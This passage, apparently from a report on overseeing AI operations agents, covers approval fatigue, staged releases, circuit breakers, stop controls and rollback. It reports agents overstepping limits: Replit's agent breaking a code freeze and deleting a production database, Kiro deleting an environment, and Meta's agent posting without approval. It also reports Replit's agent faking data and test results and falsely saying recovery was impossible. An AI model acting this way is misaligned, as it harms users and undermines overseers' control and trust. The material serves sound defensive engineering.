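If agents make 360 proposals an hour and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 720 minutes, which would require 12 people doing nothing else and taking no breaks. If only 5% need review, one person can review those 18 proposals in 36 minutes of each hour.

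If the approver needs four minutes to read a detailed request properly, or if 10% of proposals need review instead of 5%, reviewing an hour's requests takes 72 minutes. The queue then grows all day unless the approver starts to skim.

No person reviews the other 342 changes each hour. Their safety depends on the agent's permissions, tests before release, limits on how quickly the agent can act, monitoring that detects faults, and a reliable way to undo changes. It also depends on the rule that selects the 5% for review. Suppose 2% of the 360 changes are faulty, or about seven an hour. If the software picks the 5% at random, the reviewer will see a faulty change only about once every three hours. A rule that selects risky changes could show the reviewer many more of the faulty ones, provided it identifies risk correctly.

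In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that its employees were using. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code did not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

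These were coding tasks, and the checker looked for actions that users had not authorised. The access-list change would be harder to catch, because someone did ask the agent to block the old servers. A rule for sorting network changes would need information about the network as well as the request.

### Evidence that attention falls with volume

People sometimes accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. Acceptance rates alone can't show how common it is. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's description of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. A careful person would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Researchers therefore have to include dangerous commands in a test to find out whether people notice them.

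Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid professional testers responded to a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study and knew someone was evaluating them, but they didn't know what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission prompt with the dangerous one. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

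The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They caught it about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). A second human approver would have helped only a little, since at least one of two such testers working independently would catch the command about 25% of the time (1 − 0.864²).

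The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, and that they do so more often as prompts accumulate. It is weaker evidence of how often an operations engineer would do the same. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, whereas an engineer on duty knows the systems and will have to deal with the consequences. Unless session lengths were random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. No group reviewed the same commands from a human colleague, so the experiment can't separate automation bias from boredom.

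Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a language model graded the harm. Users had also mostly chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

The best long-term evidence comes from code review. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it ten months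 later.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled. The study found these changes in the reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
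| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Approvals without a comment doubled and made up nearly all of the reviewers' extra work. Such an approval isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment. But if reviewers were examining changes as closely as before, their comments would probably have increased with the number of changes.

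Quality did not obviously drop with less human review. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and all outages, and can rule out only a sudden decline in quality.

Human review fell from 89% to 68% partly because the company deliberately moved work to automated review and, late in the study, let some changes through with automatic approval. Tired reviewers therefore can't explain the whole drop. The study by He and colleagues covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending on the tools. Its reviewers could leave a pull request until the next day, while an operations approver may have minutes to decide whether to change a live router. That time pressure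 could make approval during an outage weaker than these figures suggest. On the other hand, an engineer who receives three requests a week may read each one closely.

Researchers disagree about whether people give AI-written changes less scrutiny than others. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were just as likely to receive a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and received about 9% more comments.

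*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) helps explain the difference. In code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, the review rate for pull requests without signs of AI stayed near 80%, while the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors who appear to run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Only about half of their pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of this difference came from the people and their projects. For an operations team, the number of proposals per reviewer is probably a better warning sign than whether a person or an AI wrote them.

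### Asking less often

If people pay less attention as requests accumulate, a team could ask for approval less often and choose its requests more carefully. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that line-by-line code review can't keep up with a four- to tenfold increase in code, and that persisting with it tires reviewers until they approve everything. They want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies before the agent writes anything.

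Anthropic's figures give this idea some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that people read plans before answering. It doesn't show how many errors they catch, because a user may reject a plan in favor of a different approach.

In the experiment with planted commands, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Asking less often might have kept their detection rate near 17% instead of 5%, but that is still too low for a safeguard on production systems. Better requests may help more than fewer requests, but none of these studies varied the content of requests while keeping the errors the same. The case for detailed requests therefore rests mainly on reasoning, for example that nobody could find the fault in the poor access-list request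 without investigating further.

He and colleagues recommend treating review as a limited resource. An organisation would set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside its targets for output. It would decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of what people no longer examine. In the router network, one engineer might handle at most 15 requests an hour, and the agent would wait once the engineer reached that limit.

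Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is consistent with its experiment if those reviews are rare and careful, but it would make little sense if the same person also had to approve hundreds of routine commands.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending. The outage involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, but Amazon disputes press reports about Kiro's role.

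The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had given the agent the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable."

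Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave someone the wrong access. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company received no customer enquiries about it. Amazon also told the press that AI's involvement was a coincidence, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro requests authorisation before any action.

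The two accounts are compatible on several points: an engineer had too much access, the agent could use it, and no second person checked the change. They differ over what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have chosen to. It is unclear why Kiro's default request for authorisation did not prevent the deletion. Someone may have turned it off, or approved the request without seeing what it involved.

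Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that it also gave staff extra training in using AI tools. A second person would have had a good chance of stopping the deletion if asked plainly to let the agent delete the environment, but might have approved a request to "resolve the configuration problem".

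The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Before publishing its blog post, Amazon said that this second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In the post, Amazon said it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. Both statements can be true if the incident occurred outside AWS.

### When a person carries out the agent's mistake

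An agent that has no permission to change anything can still cause damage if a person follows its bad advice. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about several failures of its shopping website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four serious incidents had occurred in one week, including a six-hour failure that prevented customers from checking out. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the scale of the damage to its own systems, which let one team's error spread further than it should have, and says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

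The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but that reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC reported that in another internal document, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the website's systems, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most critical parts of the store.

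Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, also cites a Financial Times claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a requirement. This rule would leave the reviews to a small group of people who already have little time. They might recognise outdated advice, but only if the request named the source wiki page and the date it was last updated.

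Meta had a similar incident the same month. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to Futurism. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and this let employees see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to view. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says this lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says more than two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

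A Meta spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled and that the agent only answered a question. The employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a note below it labeled it as automated, and could have avoided the problem by making other checks. *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann's article that first reported the incident from internal messages and an incident report, describes the agent as acting without approval. Her description fits the forum post, but a person changed the data's permissions, which is consistent with Meta's account.

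The incident shows a gap in the usual approach to approval. If the agent had requested the permission change itself, a well-designed gateway would have done a dry run and shown an approver who would gain access to the data. Those safeguards may not have applied because a person made the change with their own login. Putting the change itself through the same tests and approval, whoever enters the command, is more useful than warning readers that advice came from a bot, because readers can't tell from the warning whether the advice is correct.

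### Sending a risky request back to a person

Google's Actus gateway can require approval even for an agent that has permission to act alone, because the risk of an action changes with conditions. A risk assessment covers other releases in progress, active incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is how much more it can fail before it misses its reliability target. If the risk is too high, or production is behaving abnormally, Actus stops the action and sends an engineer an approval request. The agent keeps its usual permission for later requests.

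An engineer who receives such a request can consider facts missing from the assessment, such as a plan to close a nearby site for maintenance. Asking only in these cases also makes better use of the engineer's attention than asking about every action of that type.

But the method only helps if the assessment detects a risk. An agent that restarts the wrong router on a quiet night, with no other work in progress, may pass every check. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for how often Actus sends requests back, or how often engineers then refuse them.

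A major outage could also send many requests back to reviewers at once, because production would be abnormal in many places. Google's engineers have an emergency control that removes every agent's permission to act alone. If the company with 400 routers used such a control, all 360 proposals an hour would need approval, and it would need its 12 reviewers just when the engineers were busiest. Requests that nobody has time to read should therefore expire without taking effect, and the agents should have a limit on how many they can submit.

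### The EU's oversight requirement

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those intended to be safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also expects those people to remain aware of automation bias. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

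The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. An amending law has since postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and many operations agents may fall outside this category. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that shuts down overheating equipment in a data centre might qualify, while one that only adjusts routes probably would not.

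## Releasing a change in stages, monitoring it and stopping it

A change can pass its tests, get an engineer's approval and still be faulty. If the agent then applies it to all 400 routers in one run, the fault may reach many of them before anyone can react. In a staged release, the change goes first to a canary, a small part of production, and then to larger groups. A waiting period, or soak time, follows each group so that any fault has time to appear.

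The canary keeps the number of affected systems small only if the agent waits long enough for a fault to appear. In the router example, that takes five minutes. If the agent waits only three minutes after changing the first router and then changes a group of eight, all nine routers have the fault before the first alarm.

### The 400-router release

Suppose the company uses groups of 1, 8, 40 and 351 routers and waits 10 minutes after each. Ordinary software should run the release, because agents are unreliable at keeping to a stated time. The loop could look like this:

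```
lock the routers against other changes
for each group in [1, 8, 40, 351]:
    for each router in the group:
        if someone has pressed stop or a circuit breaker has tripped:
            start nothing new, call an engineer, end
        apply the change to this router
    wait 10 minutes
    result = check all routers changed so far
    if result is "healthy": continue
    if result is "unclear": hold until an engineer decides
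    if result is "faulty":  stop, request a rollback, end
unlock the routers
```

The "unclear" result covers missing data. If the monitoring system fails during the release, it reports no errors, and a loop with only "healthy" and "faulty" results might continue the release.

If a change causes a fault on every router it reaches, the release stops at the first group, with one router affected. Without the waits between groups, 30 routers would have had the fault by the first alarm.

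A fault that affects only some routers is harder to catch. Suppose it affects 1 router in 20, so 20 of the 400. If the company picks routers at random, the chance that the first n include at least one affected router is about:

chance = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Group | Routers changed so far | Group finished after | Chance that an affected router is among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 seconds | 5% |
| 8 | 9 | 11.5 minutes | 37% |
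| 40 | 49 | 28 minutes | 92% |
| 351 | 400 | 97 minutes | 100% |

There is therefore about an 8% chance that the first 49 routers all work and the last group contains all 20 affected ones. Changing that group takes nearly an hour, and the agent will typically reach the first affected router after about three minutes. If the loop checks only at the end, all 20 sites will have the fault by then. Suppose instead that monitoring runs continuously and can trip a circuit breaker partway through the group. With five minutes to detect the fault and two to halt the release, three or four sites will have the fault.

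The staged release takes 97 minutes to reach the last router, compared with 67 minutes without waits, and the final check adds another 10 minutes. This delay matters little for a routine change, but it would matter more if the change repaired an outage, because sites would be without service for longer.

The percentages assume a random selection, but affected routers usually have something in common, such as the same model or software version. If all 20 are an old model used in small shops, and the company picks its first 49 routers from its newer offices, the chance of finding the fault is zero. Deliberate selection can work better. If the company has eight router models, it can put one of each in the second group, and a fault that affects every router of one model will then show after nine routers at most.

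Groups should also cover different kinds of site, because the same model of router may carry card payments at one site and video calls at another. If a site has two routers, they should be in different groups, so that one still works if the change breaks the other.

The canary also needs to be in real use during the check. If the agent adds the faulty access-list line at the first shop at three in the morning, no card payment fails in the next 10 minutes because nobody is buying anything. The check should require a minimum number of successful payments and return "unclear" if there are too few.

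### Rate limits, locks and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps the number of changes in a given period, so that an error can't spread faster than people can detect it. A limit of one router a minute would cut the number changed before a halt from 42 to 7, but the whole job would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. The staged release stops the same fault at one router and finishes far sooner, so it is the better choice for a planned change. Rate limits are more useful for repairs, where the agent chooses its actions as it goes and nobody has divided them into groups.

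The rate limit has to cover all the agents together as well as each one alone, because ten agents that each make six changes a minute make 60 changes a minute in total.

A lock prevents two people or agents from changing the same system at once. This avoids harmful combinations of changes and makes monitoring results easier to interpret. If two changes reach a router within 10 minutes of each other and the router then fails, the team can't easily tell which one to undo.

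A lock needs an expiry time, because an agent that crashed while holding it would otherwise block everyone else. But a slow agent may carry on after its lock has expired as if it still held it. One remedy is to number the locks. If lock 17 expires, the next holder gets lock 18, and the gateway to the routers then rejects any command that carries number 17.

A circuit breaker stops an agent from taking further actions once a limit is passed, whereas a rate limit only slows the agent down. A person has to reset the breaker before the agent can continue. The breaker might trip when two routers that the agent changed fail within an hour, or when the agent has changed 20 systems without anyone checking the results.

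Breakers are especially useful against an agent that keeps retrying. AI Operator, for example, looks for a new remedy if the alert hasn't cleared, and an agent that does this with a wrong diagnosis could try one remedy after another. A counter of identical commands can catch a script, which usually retries the same command, but an agent may restart a router, then restart it with a different option, then reload its settings. The breaker should therefore count attempts per system or per incident, whatever the command. After three failed remedies for one alert, for example, the incident would go to an engineer.

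Retrying can also do harm when the first attempt worked but the reply got lost. Setting a server's memory limit to 8 gigabytes is idempotent, meaning that a second attempt has no further effect, but adding 8 gigabytes to the limit twice raises it by 16. Before retrying an action that is not idempotent, the agent should read the current state.

### What to monitor

The most important signal is whether the service works for its users. After the faulty access-list change, the router's processor, memory and connections would all look normal, and only the failed card payments would reveal the problem. Comparing changed routers with unchanged ones also helps. If payments fail through both, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps at the payment company.

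Another signal is a difference between a router's intended and actual settings. Software can read the settings back from each router and compare them with the approved plan. This finds routers that the agent skipped, changed only partly or changed wrongly, and settings that a colleague has since overwritten. The software needs its own list of the 400 routers, because an agent that missed 150 of them will also leave them out of its report.

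Monitoring the agent's own activity can warn the team before any service fails. Useful measures include how many changes it makes per minute, how often it repeats an action, how many systems it has touched and how many of its requests the tools have rejected. If an agent that normally makes five changes an hour suddenly makes 50, the team should find out why, even if every service is still working.

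The team also has to monitor systems outside the target of the change. When an agent moves one site's traffic to a spare link, that site may recover while the extra traffic overloads a link that several other sites share. A monitor that covered only the repaired site would report success.

Nobody can write an alarm for every possible effect of a change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that conventional monitoring mostly detects known kinds of failure, and they describe Detectr, a Google tool that looks for outages in what users report. It collects social media posts, support requests and forum messages, removes irrelevant ones, groups related complaints and writes a report for engineers. According to the paper, it was the main way engineers learned of many outages. Because it works only after users have been affected and complained, it is a backstop for problems that other monitoring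 of a release misses. A company with few customers might also receive too few complaints to group.

Some faults develop too slowly to appear during a short wait. Suppose a change makes a router's memory use climb from 60% by half a percentage point every 10 minutes. An alarm set at 90% won't go off for 10 hours, long after the release is complete. Comparing the trend with that of unchanged routers could reveal the rise earlier, unless normal variation hides it. For riskier changes, the company can leave the first group running overnight before continuing. It should always keep monitoring after the last group is changed.

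More sensitive checks produce more false alarms. If the loop checks all changed routers after each group, it makes 459 checks in total (1 + 9 + 49 + 400). If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a fault, the chance of at least one false alarm in a release with no faults is about 37%. Requiring two bad readings in a row cuts this to about 0.05% if the readings are independent, but whatever caused one false reading may well cause the next. It also delays the response to a real fault.

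A false alarm that only pauses the release takes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while one that triggers a rollback causes another round of changes to working routers. So it makes sense to pause on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before rolling back. If pauses become too frequent, though, engineers will start to dismiss them.

### The deletion at Replit

All these signals should come from the systems themselves, because an agent's report can be wrong in the same way as its work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. The other details come mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

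The agent's reports had become unreliable before the deletion. Lemkin wrote on July 17 that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (a check on one small part of a program), according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Gizmodo adds that the agent had built a fake algorithm that made the system appear to work. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that Lemkin later described a database of 4,000 records about fictional people.

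The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent still ran commands that wiped the live records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent acted after its database queries came back empty. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a statement that it had "panicked", but this is no better evidence of the cause than the PocketOS agent's "confession".

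The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and on July 19 he reported that it had worked. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr's account presents the agent's false statement as part of an attempt to conceal the deletion. Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, which would also explain the statement. Either way, someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

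He kept using the service and tried another freeze. On July 20 the agent broke that one too, seconds after he had posted that such freezes were impossible to enforce. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The freezes were only instructions to the agent, which kept its access to the database throughout. Enforcing them would have required removing the agent's permission to write to the database.

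Lemkin recovered the deleted database, and he had complained of fake data before the deletion. However, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a public registry, describes the data loss as permanent and the fake data as the agent's attempt to cover up its error.

A simple independent monitor that counted the executives in the database every minute would have raised an alarm when 1,206 records disappeared. A count would not have exposed the 4,000 fictional people, because added records look like normal growth, but comparing a few records with their original sources would have. Lemkin needed the unit test result directly from the software that ran the test, not from the agent's summary.

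Much of the damage was possible because the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the production database while the editor uses the development one. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed both measures but doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze.

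### Google's circuit breakers and Red Button

Google requires rate limits and automatic circuit breakers designed specifically for agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say these should prevent runaway loops and excessive resource use, and that any agent action must be "highly interruptible". They don't say where Google sets the limits or how often the breakers trip.

After an action starts, the Actus gateway keeps querying the infrastructure to check whether the operation succeeded. AI Operator separately monitors whether the alert clears. Both checks are necessary because an agent that has misdiagnosed a fault may move traffic away from a group of machines exactly as planned without fixing the fault. An alert can also clear while the move is only half complete.

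Actus also gives engineers emergency controls, which Google calls the "Red Button", to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or remove every agent's permission to act without approval. Blocking new actions lets current ones finish, while pausing can leave them half done. Removing the permission to act without approval still lets agents investigate and propose remedies, which may be valuable during an outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues intend the controls for catastrophic, complex outages but report no measurements of how quickly they work.

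Operators can also stop an agent more selectively. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to intervene: pause the agent, refer the decision to someone else, reduce the agent's permissions, modify its action, defer the action until a condition holds, or roll it back. When operators suspect a faulty diagnosis, reducing the agent's permissions to read-only may be the best first step, because the agent can keep investigating without making further changes. The paper also marks the point at which a command leaves the agent's software and takes effect elsewhere. Blocking the command is enough only before that point, since afterwards someone has to repair its effects.

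### What a stop has to cover

Pressing "stop" in common software for building agents doesn't guarantee that nothing more will happen. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several frameworks and finds that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative, meaning that the running program has to respond to the request. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue working. A2A, a protocol agents use to hand tasks to each other, can cancel only one task at a time, and the cancellation may fail.

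*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured the gap in six widely used frameworks. Its small test programs recorded exactly when an action took effect and used no language model, so that any failure would be due to the framework. All six frameworks failed at least one test. In some, an action took effect after the operator had seen a message that the run was cancelled, and in others, after the software had reported a timeout.

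Five of the frameworks could pause for approval before an action. In all five, if an agent proposed two actions in one step and only one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause. Suppose an agent proposes, in the same step, moving a site's traffic to its spare link, which needs approval, and restarting the main router, which doesn't. The router may go down while the engineer is still reading the request.

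How often this happens depends on the task. Khan found that models produced this kind of plan up to 14% of the time. In a separate experiment with live models, an action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the problem did not arise because the models made their changes one after another.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It holds actions during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. Like Google's Actus, it only works if the agent has no other route to the systems.

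Ending the agent's own process leaves several other things to deal with:

| What may remain | What could still happen | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Queued work | The queue delivers 30 router commands that the agent sent earlier | Hold the queue and remove the agent's commands |
| Running operations | A router finishes installing software and restarts | Find out how far each operation has got, then cancel it or let it finish |
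| Credentials | A second credential, created with the first, still works | Revoke both |
| Sub-agents | Another agent continues with the part of the job it received | Prevent new sub-agents, then stop the existing ones |
| Timers | A scheduled job applies the change at midnight | Delete the job |

Some of this work can continue even when an agent shows all the usual signs of having stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed action.

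Shutting down every worker involved would prevent this, but one of them may also be doing legitimate work for another task. Zhu and Wang therefore propose stopping everything that depends on one particular authorisation:

1. A central record marks the authorisation as ended, so that nobody can use it to create new credentials or tasks.
2. Each system that could receive a command sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any further command under the old authorisation.
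3. Each system lists what it accepted before its fence went up and what it passed on.
4. Software compares the lists to make sure that no message is still on its way between two systems.

The procedure confirms the stop only if everything is accounted for. If it finds live work, it reports that the task hasn't stopped. If information is missing, it reports the result as indeterminate. A timeout never counts as success. An indeterminate result is more useful to the engineer than a false confirmation because it gives them a reason to keep watching the routers.

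In Zhu and Wang's tests, a previously scheduled action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that ended the central authorisation without using fences. Runs that ended the authorisation and used fences rejected the action. The tests used no real outside services, so they support the logic of the method but don't show how well it would work across several companies' systems. A supplier that offers no way to block or query its pending work can't give the required evidence.

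### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has already made. *The Law of Stop* (2026) calls this the "blind spot" of stopping and warns that pending changes may also continue. It also describes a proposal that would require a developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Stopping a release partway can be worse than completing it or never starting it. Suppose the agent is replacing the encryption keys that routers use to communicate. If it stops after 200 routers, those with new keys may be unable to connect to those with old ones. Stopping partway can also cause problems within a single router, such as when the agent removes an old route and stops before adding its replacement.

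The software that applies the change should therefore have defined stopping points. In the pseudocode, the loop checks before each router whether someone has pressed the stop button and, if so, does not begin changing another. A router that is partway through the change either finishes it or returns to its previous settings, whichever is safer. This takes a little longer than cutting the connection immediately, but it leaves fewer routers in an untested state.

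The company can also design the change so that a partly completed release still works. For the encryption keys, the first release would make every router accept both the old key and the new one. The second would switch the routers to the new key, and the third would remove the old one. Each release could stop after any router without breaking a connection. This takes three releases instead of one, which may be worthwhile for a change that affects how routers communicate.

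Stopping an agent that is handling an outage also stops its useful work. For example, an engineer might halt every agent because of a problem elsewhere when one of them has moved only half of a failing site's traffic to a spare link. Someone then has to take over the move. The stop control should show engineers each unfinished operation, its last confirmed state and the person now responsible for it.

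### When waiting periods become a bottleneck

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that the usual canaries and waiting periods will become a bottleneck as AI increases the number of changes. In the 400-router example, each release takes 107 minutes, including the final check, and locks all the routers, so the company can complete at most 13 a day. That is enough for a company that makes five a day, but if agents raise that to 20, the queue will grow every day. Applying the changes faster could not raise the limit above 36 releases a day, because the four waits alone take 40 minutes per release.

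The company could combine several changes into one release, but that would make it harder to tell which one caused a fault. Releasing them separately on the same routers at the same time has the same drawback.

Google's proposed answer is Adaptive Progressive Rollouts, in which automatic checks would continuously assess the health of production "at machine speed" so that the pace of a release could depend on the evidence. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want this both for services that answer large numbers of requests and for systems that process data, where a fault has to be caught before other systems use the output. They say their discipline needs to invest in it, but they give no design details or results.

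Releasing a change in stages works well where evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose a fault makes 1 payment in 20 fail. The check must cover 59 payments to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). A busy shop with 60 payments a minute reaches that number in about a minute, while a small shop with six an hour takes almost 10 hours. A fixed 10-minute wait is therefore longer than necessary for the busy shop and far too short for the small one.

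However, faster checks can't detect a fault before it develops. If memory fills over 13 hours, a thousand measurements in the first minute may not reveal the problem. An adaptive release would still need a minimum wait for changes that could cause slow faults, and someone would have to decide which changes those are. It would also rely more on its automatic checks, because a check that wrongly passes a change after one minute would send the fault to the next group nine minutes earlier than the fixed schedule would.

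## Undoing a change and recovering

Stopping a release leaves the faulty change on every router that already has it. To restore service, the team can roll those routers back to an earlier recorded state or repair them with a new change. Neither may be enough, because an agent's mistake can affect more than the routers.

### Memory, systems and outside effects

Suppose an agent investigates slow card payments at one shop and wrongly concludes that the main link is faulty. It saves this conclusion to its notes, moves the shop's traffic to the spare link and orders a repair visit from the telecoms supplier. Moving the traffic back takes seconds, but the note may lead the agent to move it again the next day. Moving it back also doesn't cancel the repair visit, so the supplier will still send an engineer and charge for it.

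Nobody can directly reverse the visit, so it needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of the original. Here that means cancelling the visit, possibly for a fee. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions a theory that grades every action in advance as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. On that scale, the routing change is reversible, the visit is compensable, and an email to every shop manager about a "faulty link" is irreversible.

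Correcting the agent's memory can be harder than deleting one note, because the agent may have copied the conclusion into a summary or a saved procedure. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It finds more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It also warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. In the example, the agent might still avoid the main link even after a new test shows that it works.

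The team also needs to keep the record of what to undo somewhere safe. According to *Four conditions*, systems that reverse agents' actions usually keep this record in the same running software as the agent. If that software crashes, the record can be lost. In the paper's tests, an agent program that kept everything in one process lost every session in which a fault occurred. A log on a separate machine would survive such a crash.

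### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo command for administrators of an email server, a feature word processors had long had. They cited estimates that operators' mistakes caused roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. Administrators could already restore a backup after a mistake, but that erased everything that had arrived since the backup.

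Their method has three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay. Suppose an administrator installs a spam filter at 9:00 with a faulty rule that deletes invoices, and notices the problem at noon. Rewinding returns the server's disks to their state at 8:50. The administrator corrects the rule, and the software replays every delivery, move and deletion from 8:50 to noon. This time the filter keeps the invoices.

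To rewind, the system needs snapshots, records of everything on a disk at one moment. Brown and Patterson's software took them every 10 minutes and kept some older ones at hourly, daily and weekly intervals. Their storage equipment could hold only 31, enough to reach back up to a month. Restoring an old snapshot erased all the later ones, so an administrator who rewound too far could not have gone forward again. Brown and Patterson therefore wrote a routine that copied the old state forward and left the later snapshots in place.

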